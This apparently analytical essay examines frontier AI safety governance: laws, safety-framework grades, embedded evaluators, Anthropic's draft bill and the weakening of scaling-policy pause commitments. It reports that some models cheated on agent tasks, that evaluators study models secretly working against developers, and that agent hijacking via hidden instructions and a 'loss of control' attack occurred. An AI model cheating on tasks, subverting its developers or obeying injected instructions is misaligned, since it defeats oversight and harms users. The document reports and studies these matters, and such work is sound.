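Government testing spread without a law or an obvious commercial reward. In August 2024, OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Anthropic also reached an agreement with the institute that month. These arrangements help the developers too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. Getting expert help with a fault that would have worried its customers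 gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate even without pressure.

### What the law added

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

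All five developers with frameworks had published a first version before these duties began, but they could anticipate the duties. European negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and California's legislators introduced SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, in February 2024. The laws' effect is clearer in the later versions of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

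The laws probably matter most for practices that developers had already adopted but did not follow consistently. By 2025, leading American companies normally published a safety report with each new model. Yet Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing an early version of the model in March, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model in July. Competition had helped make the reports common, but it also gave companies a reason to release models before publishing the reports. SB 53 requires a covered developer to publish the report by the time it releases the model.

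| Practice | Before a legal duty | What the laws changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Five developers had one | Fuller versions, which a developer in California must follow |
| Report on each new model | Common, but sometimes late | A legal deadline |
| Reporting serious incidents to a government | Mostly at the company's discretion | Required in the EU and California |
| Published whistleblowing policy | OpenAI's, after a scandal | Legal protection for staff, though companies need not publish a full policy |
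| Independent audit | Almost none | SB 53 requires only that developers describe any use of outside assessors |

Public embarrassment can also change a company's behaviour. After journalists exposed contract terms that let OpenAI take back former employees' share options and required those employees to stay silent, the company removed the terms in May 2024. It later published its whistleblowing policy. By 2026, Anthropic was the only other developer in the index that had published one.

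SB 53 lets each developer decide most of what goes into its framework. The developer must follow the framework and explain any important change, but the framework can be undemanding. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit may worry a developer more. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

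Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how voluntary safety pledges began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic has tried to speed up that replacement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois. He said it had supported transparency first because nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now wanted the law to require outside testing and let the government block unsafe models. He wrote that Anthropic's peers had "come around" to its positions, without saying which companies or positions he meant.

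The effect of law therefore partly overlaps with the effect of Anthropic's example. Legislators could require frameworks more easily because several companies already had them, and Anthropic then lobbied for the requirement. If Anthropic's policy made SB 53 possible, it raised rivals' standards even at companies that would never have copied it voluntarily.

### DeepSeek and the limits of both

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 with weights that anyone could download. The company said the model was only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the model's technical report didn't mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. It was capable of running them, since its paper on the earlier R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety assessment.

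Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be truly dangerous. But he argued that a developer needs to find out whether an open-weight model is dangerous before releasing it, because it can't take the model back afterwards. He also warned that DeepSeek's silence would strengthen the case in America for cutting corners.

The new laws would probably not have covered V3.2, because they identify powerful models largely by training compute. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, from which V3.2 descends, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

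6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Later training added to this, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. California's threshold is 10²⁶. An efficient developer can come close to the leaders while staying below both thresholds, although the EU can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing this risk.

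Six months later, in June 2026, DeepSeek still had no published framework and didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The reviewers had chosen which companies to examine before DeepSeek released its next major model, V4. Z.ai and Alibaba did somewhat better, but the reviewers attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

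### Whether the gap is closing

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, and averages the results. A score of 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F.

| Developer | First safety framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | C (2.28) |
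| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | February 2025 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | None published | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | None published | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | None published | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | None published | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The grades of the three leading companies have become more alike since the index began. In 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached a C. OpenAI's latest fall was slight, leaving its score just below a C+.

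The gap between these three and most of the others is widening. In July 2026 the leaders' average score was about 2.3, and the average for the other six was about 0.75. Over the previous half-year, Meta's score rose, but the scores of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell. Even Anthropic and OpenAI received only a D+ for their plans to control future systems that might exceed human abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in that area in the previous edition.

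The grades depend on the judgment of a few experts, who decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters. The companies and indicators have also changed between editions. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The index relies mainly on public information, so it can't be used to assess how well a company protects its model weights. A company could raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming much safer.

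Tests of the models themselves, by contrast, show large differences in safety. In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks least often, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two Gemini 4 models, however, were best at resisting hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind, while an open-weight model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time.

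At least one large rival had matched or overtaken Anthropic on these two measures of product reliability. Competition may well have helped, because buyers of agents care about both faults. But the tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained attack. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the rankings will start a race to the top. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for somebody else to repeat the test that OpenAI won. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings.

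### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. OpenAI responded much faster than it had with its safety framework, which took three months. The two companies have since carried out their promises quite differently.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture and already had a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An assessor that hopes to sell more consulting has a reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

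METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR staff had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

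Anthropic did not offer these terms to everyone. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, has less access and needs permission to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had originally wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. So the evaluators had to negotiate for part of their independence, even with Anthropic, which had proposed the idea.

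OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

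These agreements allow much deeper work than OpenAI's previous arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and another researcher had only six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were sometimes wrong or overconfident.

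But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

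Access to employees is also less useful if they are afraid to talk. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report. OpenAI denies this. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones.

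Competition probably explains Altman's promise, at least in part. He made it within hours of Amodei's, and 17 days before the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provided for independent external auditors. Embarrassment over the attack on Hugging Face must have contributed too. But when OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord doesn't require access close to an employee's. A weak common standard can therefore give a company an easier target than the one it accepted under pressure from a rival.

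Amodei now wants the government to require embedded evaluators. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered with their own proposals but didn't explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

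### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or steering regulation to suit itself. Albergotti defended its leaders as sincere, but a sincere company can still favour rules that help it. Asking who would bear the cost of a rule and whether it would reduce the danger is therefore more useful than judging the company's motives.

Anthropic's published proposals would do little to keep start-ups out of the market. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's June 2026 framework would cover only developers of very large models that have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Almost all of those developers could easily afford the paperwork. Sacks's later claim that Anthropic privately wanted a much lower threshold would be more serious if true.

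In October 2026, critics gained a better argument when *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

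Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government intervene if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the wording resembles California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses the threshold to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and disclosure may be far too high for government intervention.

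The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are largely the subjects of the state laws Anthropic had helped pass. In June, the company had written that states should keep their full authority unless a strong federal law was in place. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify the exchange, and concludes that Anthropic's policy team put the company's business and political interests ahead of safety.

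Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. The draft gave officials much less power than the bill did to write new rules and to shut models down in an emergency. Bullock suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want those limits, because a president could abuse such powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after the Pentagon's ban and the export restrictions on its models. The limits could therefore protect Anthropic from unfair treatment, but they could also shield every large developer from necessary enforcement.

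Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that any override of state law should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the text to make the states' role clearer. He added that some members of Congress would reject any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulating its own bill is showing what it is asking for, so opening with a compromise was a bad sign.

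The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the broader charge. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The debate as a whole is public, but Anthropic had shared its draft only privately until somebody leaked it. The company also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Sacks described Anthropic as using regulation against its competitors. The draft bill raises a different concern, because it would have replaced stricter state rules with a weaker federal one, which would have benefited OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as much as Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei called for federal law to be a "floor, not a ceiling", with states free to set higher standards. The draft did not do this, and the promised revision will have to change it substantially if Anthropic means to follow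 Amodei's principle.

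## Do safety commitments hold when they become costly?

Until a federal law sets minimum safety requirements, frontier developers' strictest safety rules are mostly promises to themselves and the public. Such a promise can slow a rival only if the rival expects the developer to keep it even when doing so means losing money or its lead.

In the earlier two-developer example, suppose that customers pay any careful developer an extra 23. One developer promises to be careful, and its rival thinks there is a probability *p* that it will keep the promise and a probability 1 − *p* that it will be fast. The rival's expected payoff is 73*p* + 38.7(1 − *p*) if it is careful and 72*p* + 40(1 − *p*) if it is fast. Being careful is better only if *p* is more than about 57%, so the rival will still choose to be fast if it finds the promise less believable than that.

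A rival can estimate *p* from the developer's record, but a record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of whether the developer will keep hard ones. A company might publish its test results on time for years and still refuse to stop a training run when its commitments require it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The basic rule did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did.

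Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

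| Situation | Original commitment | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

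A pause would hurt Anthropic most in the last situation, because a less careful rival could overtake it. That situation is also likely to be common while the leading companies are only a few months apart.

Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It says that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and hopes that publicly grading its own progress will push its teams to meet them.

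### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

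Holden Karnofsky, who takes significant responsibility for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

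Readers disagreed about how misleading the impression was. One commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that a developer would delay a model "if needed" to have safeguards ready in time. The commenter accepted that this didn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same description did warn that responsible developers might keep their commitments while others rushed ahead.

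Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the developers had created the race themselves by stalling broad regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He said that all of them "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was just the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. Anthropic has since supported several safety laws, but its draft federal bill would have replaced some state rules with weaker ones.

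The timing also gives critics reason for suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed its promise to pause when it was getting closer to having to keep it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". That decision can't have caused the rewrite, which is so long that Anthropic must have started it earlier.

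However, a conditional promise can work where an unconditional one fails. In the earlier example without payments from customers, an unconditional promise to be careful achieved nothing, because the rival still did best by being fast. Suppose the developer instead promises to be careful only if its rival is. The rival then gets 40 if it is fast, because the developer will be fast too, and 50 if it is careful, so it does better to be careful.

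For this to work, each developer must see how careful the other is and respond before the race is over. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its rival must also believe that Anthropic would stay careful when it could gain by cheating. Version 3.0 doesn't solve either problem, though embedded evaluators could help with both.

### Smaller promises that changed earlier

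Anthropic had already revised less demanding commitments. In 2023 it promised to define the capability thresholds and warning signs for its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but it had not published the detailed tests that would warn of ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Anthropic's main list of changes didn't mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy did.

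Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, a change it called minor. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals model weights for money.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because its researchers could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The company added classifiers and tighter security, even though the classifiers blocked some legitimate customers. The 2023 policy therefore made Anthropic accept a moderate sacrifice, but the company rewrote the policy before it could require a large one.

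Later revisions to Anthropic's policy strengthened outside review but weakened the commitment to share risk reports with employees. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Under Version 3.0, the company had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all employees who have regular security clearance. By July, under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it promised unredacted copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. This change matters because employees are among the few people who can notice when the company breaks a promise.

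### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's escape clauses

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

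These conditions are easier to meet than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Most attackers can now use the rival's model. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 30% would add little to the overall risk, and its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's. A third developer could then use OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own.

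OpenAI's clause is nevertheless stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards when it is unsure what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has not promised to delay when it is unsure whether a rival is about to catch up. However, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, so much still depends on the leaders' judgment.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated what it planned to do itself from what it recommended for everyone.

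All three companies therefore allow for a careless rival making their own precautions pointless. This is sometimes reasonable, but it makes the frameworks weakest against the competitive pressure they might have helped resist. A rival that reads them learns that moving fast could release the others from some of their commitments, and has no reason to think it will make them more careful.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

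One disputed promise was never part of a published policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. Branwen thought Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, waiting for another company to move first.

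Anthropic's public statements were less definite. Its leaders said early on that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models much larger than other organisations'. The releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with a stricter reading of these statements, since both models were weaker than OpenAI's best, but the release of Claude 3 Opus was not, since it overtook GPT-4 in early 2024.

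Some Anthropic employees later said that avoiding the frontier had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Amodei may have described a current plan that his listeners took for a lasting promise, or he may have made a promise and later changed his mind. Less charitably, he may have let investors believe what they wanted to. Two people's similar impressions are evidence that he said something reassuring, but they can't establish his exact words or intentions.

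The dispute does show why rivals should give little weight to private assurances. Nobody could check whether Anthropic was keeping this one, and the company didn't have to announce any departure from it when its strategy changed.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI made its clearest early promise in July 2023, when it publicly pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new "superalignment" team. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

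Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The same month, about half a dozen people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

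The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 and none of what it secured later. If "secured" meant capacity already in use, the team's share of OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 would have been about 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2% of OpenAI's 2025 total. The share could have been larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received.

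If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep even this limited promise. Demand for ChatGPT was growing when the company made it, so giving chips to the safety team left fewer for customers and new products. OpenAI could more easily delay providing the compute because it had not said when the team would get it or how anyone would measure it, and no outsider had the power to check.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

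In autumn 2026, Anthropic's policy faced a more important test. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, and either of two conditions would meet it. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over a long period without it. For the second condition, automated research must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

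Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. At twice the rate, a year would bring two successive ninefold improvements, which multiply to 81-fold.

Measurements put Anthropic close to that threshold. In August it reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

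On 5 November, METR published a longer investigation. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took the findings and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

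Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. When it filed its prospectus on 26 October, it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had probably not met the threshold, and the next day it said that the company had. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress.

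Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until the evidence was conclusive. An acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the work that caused it is finished, and Anthropic told investors that it had noticed a previous one only afterwards. But the admission committed the company to much less than it would have a year earlier.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to protect its weights from state-backed thieves. If Anthropic couldn't provide that security, it was supposed to stop. Under version 3.4, it plans to:

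- complete ambitious security research projects
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for attacks and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' goals and behaviour systematically, partly by examining what happens inside them
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report its progress and submit the reports to outside review

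It had already launched the security research by April. It thinks such models need stronger protections, including security against the best-resourced attackers, but it includes these among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

The first delay clause in version 3.4 of the policy applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model. Anthropic could hardly have claimed this in November, when Google and OpenAI were releasing models close to its own. The second clause required strong evidence that all such competitors had contained the risk, which was just as hard to obtain. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have required the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced later that month. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause when the policy didn't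 require it to.

Outside review was the firmest requirement. Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, at least one independent reviewer must examine any risk report from which the company has removed important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish its findings, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

But readers may still be unable to check those findings. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially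 sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern about speeding up rivals is reasonable, but the secrecy also makes it harder for them to judge whether Anthropic is keeping its promises.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The update could add the binding requirements that version 3.4 lacks or replace the current plans with easier ones.

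### Who can change Anthropic's rules

Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, so it now has many more owners who might prefer faster growth to safety. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh more than shareholders' interests, which helps protect them legally if they delay a profitable model. The duty doesn't require them to delay it, because they can also conclude that releasing the model serves humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so people a model might harm can't use it to stop a release.

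The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power, because it can generally elect and remove the majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, which lets them choose the remaining directors. Anthropic's ordinary public shares have one vote each, while strategic business partners mostly hold shares that normally have none. Employees can vote on limited matters through a separate class of shares.

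| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the safeguards are adequate | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The board, through its general authority over the company |
| Going ahead mainly because rivals' models pose similar risks | The chief executive and the same officer | The board or the Trust, by refusing approval |
| Changing the safety policy | The board, after a proposal by the chief executive and the officer | The Trust, but only by replacing directors |
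| Choosing most of the directors | The Trust | The founders and employees together |
| Choosing the other directors | The founders, who hold a majority of the votes | No group of outside shareholders |

The Trust can refuse to let Anthropic justify a serious risk mainly by its rivals' carelessness. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only if it acknowledges that this is its main reason. If the chief executive and the responsible officer conclude that the safeguards are good enough in themselves, they only have to inform the board and the Trust.

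The Trust has only indirect control over the policy. The board must consult the trustees before changing the policy but can go ahead even if they object. The trustees could then replace the directors they had chosen. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, so even this power is not final.

These arrangements protect Anthropic's commitments well against shareholders who want to abandon them for profit, but much less well if the founders decide that a commitment is a mistake. Anthropic's staff wrote and defended the February 2026 rewrite months before the company had any public shareholders. Employees could resist a later change by refusing to side with the founders against the Trust, but many own shares and would also gain from faster growth. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and its trustees would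 then decide whether to keep the founders' promises.

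## What happens when one developer slows down on its own?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a model or stopped training one without a promise from their rivals to do the same. Slowing down alone can make sense even for a company that cares only about profit, because real developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. It would help only the rival if both companies had to choose once between being careful and being fast, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

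### A race in which firms can pause

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh finished *Cooperating against Catastrophe* twelve days after Amodei's September essay. They wanted to know when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1.

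A disaster could occur only if the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms ignore harm to everyone else, and would slow down more readily if they cared about it.

In the model's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance at the same pace as safety. But if safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting. It is therefore easier for firms to start cooperating before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

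Whether this cooperation can last depends on the risk of disaster. Let *h* be the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the payoff from racing as much as the model's actual rate does.

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because both firms earn more by racing.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, endless racing is impossible, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.
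- In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

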